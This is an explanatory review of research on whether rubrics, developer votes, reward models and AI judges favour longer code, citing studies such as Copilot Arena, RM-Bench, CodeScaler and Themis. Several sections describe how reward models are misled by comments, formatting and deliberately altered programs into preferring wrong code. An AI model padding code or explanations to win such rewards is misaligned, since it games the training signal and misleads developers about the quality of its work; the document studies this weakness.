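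Three AI judges then compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't have it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63 and conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80. For the comparison without the rubric, the judges had instructions to mark down answers that listed many items but got several wrong, which may have made them harsher on long answers than an ordinary AI judge.

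Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between rubrics and length as correlational. Length and the share of presence criteria met both rose during training, so they would be correlated even if something else lengthened the answers. GRPO, the training algorithm, is an obvious candidate.

An experiment in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes that explanation less likely to be complete. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO on rubrics from the same collection, but changed the reward. The ordinary rubric reward measures recall, the share of the desired content that the answer covers. Their version also measures precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. It combines the two with a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. With equal weights, an answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision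 of 0.2 scores only 0.32.

Repetition also lowers the score. The reward splits one point of credit per criterion among the sentences that address it, so five sentences making the same point receive a fifth each and may fall below the threshold for counting as necessary. The new reward made answers 2.6 times shorter than the ordinary rubric reward did, at similar coverage. On medical prompts, the trained model's win rate against the original rose from 10.6% to 68.0%. Because both versions used GRPO, the difference in length must come mainly from the reward.

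### What a checklist for code might reward

A checklist for code could have the same effect, though this is an inference from medicine and science. For the two programs that total each customer's orders, a rubric might give four points for correct totals and one point each for a docstring, comments that explain the steps, a check that the file exists and an example call. The 40-line program would score all eight points, for a reward of 1.0, and the eight-line program would score four, for a reward of 0.5, even though both pass every test. An added criterion, "contains nothing the task does not need", would have to be worth four points just to make their rewards equal.

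Developers can design rubrics that avoid this. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) includes instructions for writing rubrics to compare the work of coding agents, which are models that do programming tasks in many steps. The instructions allow negative criteria for critical flaws and warn against vague criteria such as "thoroughness" unless the rubric defines what concrete evidence to look for. But they also suggest criteria about edge cases and tests, which an agent may be able to meet only by writing more code.

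*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 12,000 programming problems, using rubrics and unit tests, and compared methods by their pass rates on four benchmarks. The version that scored reasoning step by step did best on three. Pass rates don't measure program length, so the effect of rubrics on code length remains a prediction.

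### Rewarding longer reasoning on purpose

Sometimes developers want more text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, trained models to write a program, read the result of a failed test and revise the program. Most of the reward comes from the tests: 1.0 for passing all of them, 0.2 for passing at least half, 0 for passing fewer and −0.1 for passing none. A smaller part rewards improvement over earlier attempts. A response in a valid format also earns a bonus:

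bonus = 0.1 × (0.8 × reasoning-length score + 0.2 × keyword score)

The keyword score depends on how often certain words appear in the reasoning. If both scores run from 0 to 1, longer reasoning adds at most 0.08 points, a tenth of the 0.8 points gained by passing all the tests instead of half.

The total reward is capped at 1, and a program that passes every test already earns 1 without the bonus. The bonus therefore matters only when a program fails at least one test. If every program in a GRPO group fails equally badly, the bonus could determine which response training reinforces, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would magnify even a tiny difference in the bonus.

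Chen and colleagues also capped the whole response at 6,144 tokens, partly to prevent overlong reasoning, whereas the untrained models needed up to 16,384. The bonus therefore encouraged reasoning only within that limit, and it gave no direct credit for a longer program.

However, reasoning can also appear inside code. In preliminary experiments, the untrained models sometimes reasoned at such length in code comments that they never finished the program. A line count would include that reasoning as code.

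Other rewards for code encourage brevity. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent trained with a reward that combines unit tests with incentives for clean, efficient behaviour. It reports a higher pass rate on code repair and lower token use. The token count covers the agent's whole interaction with its tools, so the drop could come from fewer wasted steps rather than shorter programs.

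## Do developers prefer longer code?

Developers show no consistent preference for longer code. When they chose between two edits to their own code, they tended to favour models that wrote shorter responses. When they chose between two completions in the same editor, they picked the longer one slightly more often. Experts who compared lightly and heavily commented versions of the same program agreed with each other about as often as if they had rated at random. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) assumes that people prefer concise code, but the votes so far neither confirm nor refute this.

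### Edits: models with shorter responses did better

Copilot Arena is an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. It shows programmers suggestions from two anonymous models and records which suggestion they choose. To request an edit, a user highlights some code and types an instruction such as "fix the syntax please". The two suggestions then appear side by side as diffs, which mark every line the model would add or remove.

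Chi, Chen and colleagues, in *Code Editing in Copilot Arena*, analysed more than 3,000 votes on edits by six models. They compared each model's response length in tokens with its success in the votes, and found that people tended to prefer shorter responses, whereas votes on chat answers usually favour longer ones.

This comparison is between models, so it has only six data points. Suppose one model writes good edits of about 10 lines and another writes worse ones of about 20. The first will win most of its votes, and short edits will look popular even if no voter cares about length. Chi and colleagues also warn that the pattern may reflect the quality of the models.

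The six models also had similar scores, from 993 for Llama 3.1 405B to 1,058 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With that gap, the top model would win about 59% of direct comparisons with the bottom one. With so few models and such small gaps, a single good model that writes briefly could produce the whole pattern.

The requests also call for different amounts of code. Some users wanted an error fixed, while others wanted a new function, a docstring or a set of tests. Half of the instructions had 34 characters or fewer, which leaves the size of the change up to the model. A short response is usually right for a syntax fix but may be inadequate for a request for tests, so an overall preference for short responses could simply mean that many users wanted small fixes.

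### Completions: longer code did slightly better

Copilot Arena also automatically shows two completions, one above the other, when the user pauses while typing. The user can accept the top one with Tab, accept the bottom one with Shift+Tab, or ignore both. Accepting a completion counts as a vote for it. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen et al., 2025) reports 11,604 such votes from 1,642 users on ten models over three months.

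These votes measure preferences about code length fairly directly, because a completion goes straight into the file with no prose around it. Chi and colleagues added completion length and response time to a Bradley–Terry regression, much as LMSYS added style to its analysis of chat votes. Length had a coefficient of 0.21 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32), so longer completions won more often than the models' strengths alone would predict. Chi and colleagues used the regression to check their ranking, which barely changed, and did not discuss the direction of the length effect.

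The effect is about as small as the one LMSYS found. By the same calculation, if two models were equally strong, a completion one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 55% of the time.

Even that estimate may be too high. The coefficient for response time was −0.17, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.00, which suggests that slower models lost votes. But users can't tell which model was slower, because the extension waits until both completions are ready before it shows either. Longer completions generally take longer to generate, so a regression has difficulty separating the two effects. It may have overestimated the effect of length and offset part of the error with the negative coefficient for response time.

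Position mattered far more than length. Users accepted the top completion 86% of the time, although the extension ordered the two randomly. The simplest explanation is that 72% of votes went to the top completion whatever it contained, and the other 28% split evenly between top and bottom. Even if length had decided every vote in that 28%, the longer completion would have won only 64% of all votes. A small length effect in the full data could therefore hide a stronger preference for length among the users who compared the two.

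The votes also leave out the cases where code bloat would matter most. A developer who finds both completions too long keeps typing and casts no vote. The extension served over 4.5 million suggestions, and fewer than 1% of them led to a vote. By default it also limits each completion to 20 lines, so the 40-line program for customer totals could not have appeared. At this length, the longer completion may simply finish a function that the shorter one leaves half-written, in which case a vote for it would show a preference for more finished work rather than for padding.

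The results for edits and completions don't necessarily conflict. The edit analysis compares whole models, whereas the completion regression accounts for how strong each model is. Developers could prefer the longer of two suggestions from equally good models even if the best models usually write short ones. Running the same regression on the edit votes would show whether edits really differ from completions.

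### Experts disagree about comments and functions

When people vote between two models' suggestions, the suggestions can differ in every respect at once. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the features that contribute to code bloat. They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solve the same problem but differ in one of four features: commenting, modularity (how far the code is split into separate functions and modules), computational complexity or readability.

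Comments and extra functions helped make the 40-line solution long. To create the 765 pairs on commenting and the 706 on modularity, the researchers took existing programs that had little of the feature and asked a language model, CodeGemma-7B, to write versions with a lot of it. In the commenting pairs, the share of lines that were comments differed by 26 percentage points on average. In one pair, the heavily commented version of a short Fibonacci function has comments on nearly every branch, including one saying that the function returns 0 when the input is 1.

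The raters were 73 people with a background in software engineering and a degree in computer science. Three of them rated each pair of programs on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option. Disagreement is the average difference between two raters' scores for the same pair.

| Feature | Average gap between two experts |
|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 |
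| Modularity | 1.81 |
| Computational complexity | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |

If the experts had picked numbers at random, with all six equally likely, the average gap would have been 1.94. One expert's rating of a commenting pair is therefore a very poor predictor of another expert's rating.

In many of these gaps, the experts must have favoured different programs, not just the same program more or less strongly. When three experts all favour the same program, their ratings can differ by at most 1.33 points on average. The average difference for commenting was 1.93, so they must have split on at least 30% of those pairs. The same calculation gives at least 24% for modularity. The true shares are probably much higher, because these minimums assume the most extreme ratings possible.

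The experts could still lean one way on average, but that average would poorly predict what any one developer wants. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn the average and apply it to everyone, including the many who disagree with it.

Each expert may have had a consistent taste, so their disagreement doesn't mean they were careless. In a separate survey, 25 developers said that choices about comments and modularity depend on the project's or company's requirements. Some raters explained their choices in writing. One rejected a program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers as "more verbose and harder to maintain", because it also calculated coefficients that the task did not need. Another slightly preferred a less efficient program because its comments were more precise.

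The design has weaknesses as a measure of reactions to length. The interface labeled one program's commenting "minimal" and the other's "extensive", so some raters may have applied their general policy on comments instead of judging the code. CodeGemma-7B wrote the heavily commented versions, and its comments often restate the line below, so raters who disliked those versions may have disliked that model's comments rather than comments in general. Raters also worked fast. A pilot suggested a pace of about 90 pairs an hour, or 40 seconds per pair.

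### What developers judge well

Developers could also choose a worse program because it is longer. CodePrefBench, a benchmark of 1,364 code comparisons, allows a rough check on this, because most of its pairs have a right answer. That answer is based on tests of correctness in 660 pairs, a count of processor instructions to compare speed in 352, and a security analyser's results in 207. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 18 developers judge the pairs and took the majority verdict of three developers on each.

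The developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. These scores count a tie as half right, which hides an important difference between the categories, so the results below separate out the ties.

| | Right program | Tie | Wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

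The security score was low mostly because developers often saw no difference between the programs. When they did choose one, they were right 87% of the time on security, compared with 93% on correctness and 78% on efficiency. Their confidence was a poor guide to their scores. None reported low confidence in any category, and they were more often very confident about security than about efficiency.

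Liu and colleagues attribute the mistakes to overlooked details and a lack of specialist knowledge. In one task, all three developers missed that the program should count only lower-case letters. In a security pair, all three preferred the version that would let an attacker run commands on the machine. The study does not report how accuracy varied with length, but its results imply that length could have led developers to choose the incorrect program in at most 5.7% of the correctness pairs.

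That limit applies to careful reading, since developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair. The median Copilot Arena user, by contrast, voted on completions after seven seconds. CodePrefBench also removes comments by default from the pairs that have a right answer, so these results can't show whether comments make a faulty program more convincing.

The other 145 pairs record developers' personal preferences. For each of 309 tasks, the researchers sampled eight solutions from one model, DeepSeek V2, and selected the two whose text differed most. Three developers then said which solution they would use, or skipped the pair if they had no preference. The benchmark includes only the pairs on which their preferences did not conflict, fewer than half of the 309.

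These pairs would be useful for studying length because both programs come from the same model, so developers can't prefer one just because a stronger model wrote it. But a preference for the longer program could still reflect better code. The selection also removes the cases in which developers disagreed, so any preference for longer or shorter programs among the 145 would overstate how far developers agree.

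### Voting after running the code

It is hard to tell which of two long programs works by reading them, so BigCodeArena, a public voting site modelled on Chatbot Arena, runs both and shows the results. Users can click through a generated web page, play a generated game or edit the code and run it again. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models over five months. They kept 4,731 votes for their rankings, excluding conversations that had fewer than two turns or in which no code ran.

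In one example, a user asked for a photo gallery website. Both programs looked reasonable as source code, but only one produced a working and attractive page. Someone reading the source might have voted for whichever program looked more thorough. Voters who compare the pages don't need to read the code, so comments and unused helper functions are less likely to win or lose votes.

Running the code might also give voters a new reason to favour long programs. A longer program may produce a page with more buttons, animations and options, and voters may like that. That would be a preference for features, but the training signal would still favour longer code. To test these possibilities, people would need to judge the same pairs with and without running the code.

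Indirect evidence suggests that voters responded to what they saw on the screen. Zhuo and colleagues asked AI judges to predict the votes, first from the code alone and then with screenshots and other output. Most judges improved with the output, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose accuracy rose from 58.7% to 66.2%. The output evidently contains information about people's preferences that the judges could not work out from the code.

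To make comparisons fairer, one version of the study's main rankings includes only pairs that ran in the same environment, such as the same web framework, and another includes only pairs in the same programming language. The order of the models stayed much the same. Some languages need more lines than others, so matching the language removes one reason for differences in length, but two Python programs can still be very different lengths. These rankings therefore can't show whether voters favoured longer code among programs that worked equally well.

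Voters could also rate correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design. Separate ratings could help, since voters might prefer a long program's interface but consider the program harder to maintain. But the ratings were optional, and a person who tries a program once on a website has little reason to think about maintaining it.

### Does it matter who has to keep the code?

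The results may be mixed because people judge code differently when they have to keep it. A developer who accepts an edit has to read, test and maintain every line. Someone voting in a chat window may never use the program and can reward an answer for looking thorough. If so, developers at work should favour shorter code than chat voters do.

There is some evidence that the setting affects which models people prefer. The ranking from Copilot Arena's completion votes correlated at 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. These figures come from at most ten models, and the tasks differ as well as the setting. Most Copilot Arena completions fill a gap in existing code, which only 2.6% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts ask for. The correlations also don't show that length caused the rankings to differ.

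The evidence on length itself is mixed. The edit votes fit the explanation, but the completion votes do not, even though developers also have to keep the lines of any completion they accept. Perhaps extra lines add little work in a completion of at most 20 lines, while a finished function saves typing. An edit changes existing code, so each additional change is one more thing to check. This would reconcile the two results, but neither analysis tested it.

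The effort of maintaining code is also untested as a cause. Copilot Arena records a choice made within seconds, before the developer has had to debug or change the code, so at best the vote reflects how the developer expects that work to go. A better measure would track which lines of the accepted code the developer later deletes. Chi and colleagues leave such measures to future work.

These studies also do not establish that chat voters judge code by its appearance. Researchers could test this with two programs that pass the same tests, one of which contains lines the task does not require. They would show both programs to people in a chat window and to developers working in the file where the code has to go.

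## Do reward models and AI judges prefer longer code?

Some reward models and AI judges prefer longer code, but there is better evidence that they favor the explanations and comments that come with code than that they favor longer programs. In one controlled test, a leading 2024 reward model chose the wrong answer to a programming task about 69% of the time when that answer was presented more elaborately. For a 2026 reward model that receives only the code, the wrong programs it ranked first were longer on average than the correct programs it ranked first, though harder problems could explain much of the difference. AI judges differ in their preferences. Compared with developers, several gave more weight to explanations in chat but less to explicit, documented code in the editor.

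### The mistakes of a code reward model

CodeScaler, the reward model that Zhu and colleagues built to choose among programs, is a useful test case because it scores only the program, not the surrounding prose or reasoning. Given one correct and one incorrect program, it scores the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. Correct programs average 10.94 points and incorrect ones 3.77.

Zhu and colleagues looked for patterns in its errors. They used groups of programs that an eight-billion-parameter model had written for the same problem during reinforcement learning, along with the test results. They left out groups in which every program passed or every program failed. In each remaining group, they checked the programs with the highest and lowest scores. The highest-scoring program was wrong in 347 groups, and the lowest-scoring program was correct in 166.

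| Error | Compared with | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong program ranked first (347) | Correct programs ranked first | Code 28% longer, 37% more algorithmic keywords, reasoning 38% longer |
| Correct program ranked last (166) | Wrong programs ranked last | Response half as long, several functions 32% more often, recursion 18% more often |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that CodeScaler partly uses length and keywords as signs of quality and scores concise solutions too low. However, the 28% refers to the code, whereas "half as long" refers to the whole response, including reasoning that the reward model never received. The second row is weak evidence about code, because a response can be half as long and still contain a program of ordinary length.

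The second row also suggests that CodeScaler does not reward every kind of code bloat, since the correct programs it ranked last were more likely to be split into several functions.

### A wrong program with a higher score

One pair of programs illustrates such an error. The input is a row of black and white balls, written as 1s and 0s, and the task is to count the swaps of neighbouring balls needed to move all the black ones to the right. Each black ball has to pass every white ball that starts to its right, so the answer is the number of such pairs.

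The correct program reads the row from left to right. At each white ball, it adds the number of black balls so far to the total. The wrong program does the same from right to left, so it counts the swaps needed to move the black balls to the left instead.

The input "10", a black ball followed by a white one, needs one swap and is enough to distinguish the correct program from the wrong one. The correct program counts one black ball, reaches the white ball and returns 1. The wrong program starts at the white ball, adds nothing because it has counted no black balls, and returns 0.

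CodeScaler gave the correct program (278 characters) a score of 3.97, about the average for incorrect programs. It gave the incorrect program (661 characters) a score of 7.53. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a 97% probability that the incorrect program is better.

Without comments, the two programs are nearly the same length. Five comments, with their indentation, account for about 330 of the wrong program's 383 extra characters, and the correct program has no comments. The comments mostly restate the line below, much like those in the 40-line solution for customer totals. The first also mentions black balls "to the right", which echoes the wording of the task and might make the program look like a closer match.

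A single example chosen for illustration can't show that the comments caused the higher score, because the programs also differ in their variable names and loop direction. A direct test would be to delete the five comments, score the program again and see how much of the 3.56-point gap disappears.

### Could harder problems explain the averages?

Each group has only one top program, so the 28% difference is between wrong and correct top programs from different groups, and mostly for different problems. Hard problems tend to need longer programs. They also leave the reward model fewer correct programs to choose from, so its top choice is more likely to be wrong.

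An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half the problems are easy and need 20 lines, the other half are hard and need 40, and length doesn't affect the reward model's scores. Its top choice is correct on 90% of the easy problems and 60% of the hard ones. Four fifths of its wrong choices then come from hard problems, so the wrong choices average 36 lines. Its correct choices average 28 lines because more of them come from easy problems. Without any length bias, the wrong choices are 29% longer, almost exactly the difference that Zhu and colleagues found.

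The same argument applies to the correct programs ranked last. On an easy problem most programs pass, so the one ranked last is more likely to be correct, and it is also likely to be short.

The reasoning figures support this explanation. The reasoning before the top-scoring programs that were wrong was 38% longer, and models often reason for longer when a problem is harder. The longer reasoning can't have raised the score directly, because CodeScaler scores only the extracted code. But it might also lead to longer programs for the same problem, so the figure doesn't prove the explanation.

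Length bias would produce the same pattern. If length raises the score, a wrong program is more likely to rank first when it is long, and a correct one is more likely to rank last when it is short. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare programs for the same problem with the same test result. Difficulty could not explain why the longer ones scored higher, if they still did.

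### Where the preference could come from

Zhu and colleagues used unit tests to label CodeScaler's 52,574 code pairs, so if the model favours length, human raters did not introduce that preference through the code data. The passing programs may have been longer than the failing ones, for instance because they handled more unusual inputs. CodeScaler would then have learned a real connection between length and correctness, but relying on it for every program could still cause errors.

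CodeScaler may also have inherited the preference, because Zhu and colleagues started with Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model, rather than an ordinary language model. If Skywork-Reward-V2 favored longer or better-explained answers, that preference could have remained after the extra training on code. Scoring the same programs with both models would show whether the extra training strengthened or weakened the preference.

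Another part of the training may have made the reward model more sensitive to wording. To stop a policy from being rewarded for irrelevant code, the researchers added pairs in which the worse program solved a different problem, increasing the data by about 30%. This lowered the average score of such programs from −6.87 to −14.85. But a reward model can easily recognise a program written for the task by the words they share, and comments that restate the task contain many of those words. A reward model that learned this shortcut would score commented programs higher even if it had no preference for length.

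### The same answer, plain and elaborate

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) varied the presentation of answers to the same problems. For each of 228 programming tasks, they took one GPT-4o answer that passed the unit tests and one that failed. GPT-4o's usual answers were detailed and formatted with headings, lists and bold text. They had it produce two more versions of each answer, one without the formatting and one that was concise.

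A reward model then compares every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one. The benchmark groups these nine comparisons by which answer has the more elaborate style.

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct answer detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
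| Correct answer detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model whose scores didn't depend on style would be equally accurate on easy, normal and hard comparisons. A model that scored only style, and scored the elaborate version higher, would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score of the nearly 40 reward models in the study. In the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, it chose the correct answer 46.6% of the time across chat, mathematics, code and safety, but only 30.7% of the time on code alone. Its average on code across the three difficulty levels was 54.5%, so it scored about 66% on the easy and normal comparisons combined.

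The reward models were worse at judging code than their overall scores suggest. The same model averaged 70.1% across all four subjects, helped by 95.7% on safety. On code, every model in the full results averaged between 48.6% and 59.4%, where guessing would score 50%. A reward model that barely distinguishes working programs from broken ones has little except style to base its scores on.

The differences in length were also much smaller for code than for chat. Correct code answers averaged 503 tokens in the concise version, 628 in the detailed one and 664 with formatting. For chat, the averages were 40, 351 and 423. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer was therefore at most about 30% longer on average for code, but could be ten times as long for chat. Yet Skywork's accuracy on these hard comparisons was similar, at 30.7% for code and 33.9% for chat. Either a little explanation has a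 large effect on the score, or a small effect is enough to decide the comparison when the reward model can't tell which program works.

### Most of the extra length was not code

One task in Liu and colleagues' benchmark is to write a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with ties going away from zero, so 14.5 should become 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in `round`, which turns 14.5 into 14.

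The program barely changes between the three versions of this wrong answer. The detailed version adds a description of the steps, and the formatted version puts those steps in a numbered list and adds a comment above each line of code. The benchmark therefore measures preference for explanations, formatting and comments much more than preference for longer programs. A reward model could do badly on the hard comparisons and still score an 8-line and a 40-line program equally when neither comes with an explanation.

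The explanation added in the detailed version falsely states that Python's function rounds ties away from zero, as the task requires. The concise version does not include this claim, so a reward model that picks the detailed wrong answer may have accepted the false statement instead of rewarding length. This would be a serious weakness, but removing length from the reward would not necessarily fix it.

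Not every reward model favoured explanations. Liu and colleagues noticed that tulu-v2.5-13b-uf-rm strongly preferred answers that contained only code. Training with that reward model would push a language model towards less prose, but the benchmark gives no reason to expect shorter programs.

The hard comparisons may also exaggerate how much style matters during training. In reinforcement learning, the competing answers come from the same policy, which tends to present its code consistently. Liu and colleagues therefore used accuracy on the normal comparisons to check whether the benchmark predicted how well a policy would learn to code. Smaller differences in comments and explanations would still occur, and a reward model could favour an answer because of them.

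Style affects newer reward models much less than older ones, but it still has some effect. Zhu and colleagues ran the same benchmark on CodeScaler and on the model it started from.

| Reward model | Code, all comparisons | All subjects, easy | All subjects, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 54.5% | 89.0% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 73.6% | 91.8% | 67.0% |
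| CodeScaler-8B (2026) | 76.9% | 92.5% | 71.8% |

The gap between easy and hard comparisons fell from 42 points for the first model to 21 for the last. These figures cover all four subjects, so the gap for code alone may differ. CodeScaler also has a smaller gap than its starting model, which suggests that training on test results weakened an existing preference for elaborate answers rather than creating one.

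### Do AI judges want what developers want?

Unit tests can show that a judge picked a broken program, but not whether it gives explanations or brevity more weight than a developer would. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 13 automated judges with those of developers. Eleven were language models that gave a verdict, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and two were reward models.

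The study covered three settings, with about 500 pairs of answers in each: completions from Copilot Arena, edits that developers had requested in their editor, and answers to coding questions on Chatbot Arena. For completions, the researchers kept only votes for the second suggestion, because a user who accepts the first may not have read the second.

The judges were poor at predicting developers' choices. The best judge agreed with developers on 68% of completions, 67% of chat answers and 56% of edits, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. Chance would give 50%. Human annotators also found some of these choices hard to predict. On a sample of 30 pairs per setting, their majority view matched the original user's choice for 83% of completions, 70% of chat answers and 67% of edits.

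To find out why judges and developers disagreed, Mittal and colleagues used a method called TRACE. GPT-4o and three engineers described how the answers in sample pairs differed, and a language model merged their descriptions into ten items, such as error handling or conciseness, for each setting. GPT-5.1 then recorded which answer in each pair did better on each item, or whether they were equal. The researchers fitted one logistic regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's. An item's coefficient measures how strongly the choices favour the answer that does better on that item. Subtracting the developers' coefficient from the judge's shows whether the judge gives the item more or less weight than developers do.

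| Setting | What the item measures | Judges that clearly differed from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Clear, detailed explanation of the code | GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Skywork Critic gave it more weight |
| Completions | Explicit, self-explanatory code | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Prometheus 2, Skywork Critic and GRM-Gemma-2B gave it less weight |
| Edits | Detailed documentation and explicit code | DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B gave it less weight, Skywork Critic more |
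| All three | Conciseness | None |

In chat, GPT-5's coefficient for explanations was 0.355 higher than the developers'. If developers were evenly split between two answers that differed only in how well they explained the code, GPT-5 would pick the better-explained one about 59% of the time. The gaps for the other three judges were slightly smaller. Mittal and colleagues summarise this as judges preferring longer explanations and people preferring shorter ones. But the gaps show only that the judges valued explanations more than developers did, and developers could have valued them too.

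Inside the editor, several judges show the opposite pattern. They gave less weight than developers did to descriptive names, documentation and fully written-out steps, all of which can make code longer. In one completion, the developer chose a version that handled the first day of a list of stock prices separately. Five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts preferred a more minimal loop that treated every day the same way. A reward built from such verdicts could make code less explicit than developers want.

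Some judges favoured other features that can add code. Skywork Critic gave modular code more weight than developers did, in both chat and edits, and o3-mini and GRM-Gemma-2B did the same for flexible, general-purpose completions. None of the judges clearly overvalued error handling, even though unnecessary checks are a common form of code bloat.

### Why the result on conciseness is inconclusive

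Mittal and colleagues list 35 statistically detectable gaps between judges and developers in TRACE, and none concerns conciseness. Judges could still have a length bias. If judges and developers favoured longer code to the same degree, the gap would be zero, and a moderate gap could go undetected with about 500 pairs.

The items also overlap. A chat answer with a long explanation may score better on explanation and worse on conciseness, and the regression has to divide the effect between the two. A judge's preference for longer answers could therefore appear as a preference for explanations. The conciseness item for chat measures more than length, since it includes whether the answer sticks to the requested change. An answer that redesigns the whole program would score badly on it, but so might a short answer about the wrong thing. Adding the actual lengths of the code and the prose to the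 regression separately would show more directly whether judges prefer longer code.

The result on explanations also has a weakness, because the researchers left out chat questions that mainly asked for an explanation. The remaining users wanted code written or changed, so they probably cared less about explanations than the average person who asks a chatbot about code.

With 13 judges and ten items in each of three settings, the study made 390 comparisons. Of these, 35 were significant at the 95% level, but about 20 would be expected by chance. The test for individual judges also treats the developers' coefficient as exact, although it is estimated from only about 500 votes. If that estimate were too low for explanations, all four judges would appear to overvalue them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

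Finally, the prompts told the judges not to let length influence them. If the instruction worked, judges without it might prefer long explanations more strongly. Otherwise, a sentence in the prompt is not enough to align a judge's preferences with developers'.

### Can reward models recognise maintainable code?

A reward model that could recognise readable, maintainable code might score bloated code lower even if it had learned a bias towards length. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) tested existing reward models for this ability and trained new ones. Their benchmark contains about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages, including 1,499 pairs that concern readability and maintainability.

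Most of those 1,499 pairs come from GitHub, where developers record each change to a project as a commit. The researchers looked for commits that changed a single file to improve its style and that the project had accepted. They counted the file after the change as the better one. The table gives the share of pairs in which a reward model scored the better program higher.

| Reward model | Correctness | Readability and maintainability |
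|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 46.4% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 73.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 75.1% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 75.5% |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8% | 86.1% |

Athene-RM-70B was the best of the existing reward models at recognising readable code, but it got a quarter of the pairs wrong. AceCodeRM-32B, which was built for code, did no better than guessing. A few models that write out their evaluation as text scored far lower, one under 12%. Paul and colleagues note that text-based scores are coarse, so these models may often have given both programs the same score, which would not count as correct. Their low results therefore probably don't show a preference for unreadable code.

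Learning which programs pass their tests did not help reward models judge readability. CodeScaler and its two smaller versions each scored 1.4 to 2.3 points lower than the Skywork model it started from. Paul and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model reached 62.3% on readability when trained on correctness alone, compared with 86.1% when trained on all five of their criteria.

These scores do not measure length bias. A commit can improve a file by adding a docstring, which makes it longer, or by deleting unused code, which makes it shorter. A reward model that always chose the longer program would judge only the first correctly. The benchmark could test for length bias by comparing a model's accuracy on commits that lengthened the file with its accuracy on commits that shortened it.

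### Programs altered to fool the reward model

Paul and colleagues also tested reward models on pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect, altered in various ways to mislead a judge. The alterations should not affect a reward model that checks only whether a program works.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B chose the correct program in about 57% of these pairs, compared with 87% on ordinary tests of correctness. The two tests use different programs, so the tricks may not explain the whole drop. Greater size helped little, since the 70-billion-parameter Athene model was right only 52–54% of the time. The largest Themis model did best, at 81–83%.

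CodeScaler scored between 72% and 75%, well above the Skywork model it was built on. Its training slightly reduced its ability to recognise readable code but made it much less likely to be misled about correctness. Given this result and its smaller gap between easy and hard comparisons on RM-Bench, any remaining preference for length more likely came from Skywork than from the test-based pairs.

The main results show that surface changes can mislead a reward model about code. They report accuracy by programming language, not by type of trick, so they give no separate figure for added length or comments. Measuring their effect would require a test that adds only comments or unnecessary lines and leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

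## Does length bias make generated code longer than it needs to be?

Length bias may make generated code longer, but no published study appears to have shown that it does. It would do so only if preference data favoured longer code, reward models learned that preference, training raised the reward score by lengthening responses, and the added length went into the program rather than the surrounding prose. The evidence on the first two conditions is mixed, and nobody seems to have tested the last two directly on code. The closest experiment used preference pairs based on test results and running time, and it made programs shorter.

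Kadam reviewed research from July 2021 to October 2026 and considers a link from RLHF and GRPO to verbose code plausible but not directly studied. Kadam also knows of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. Researchers rarely look for such side effects. Only 70 of the review's 628 studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were meant to improve.

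### Is generated code too long?

Some generated code is longer than it needs to be. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 coding agents 36 problems in which each agent had to keep extending its own program as the requirements changed. They defined verbosity as the share of lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other code in the program. Typical waste included rebuilding a list by hand instead of filtering it, checking for an empty list on every pass through a loop, and creating a variable for a value that the program uses only once.

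The agents' code had an average verbosity of 0.44, 2.3 times the average of 0.19 for 473 open-source Python repositories. Only 18 of the repositories exceeded the agents' average. Hobby projects (0.21) were barely more verbose than major ones (0.19), so a lack of polish doesn't fully explain the difference. Even GPT 5.5, the least verbose agent, scored 0.32.

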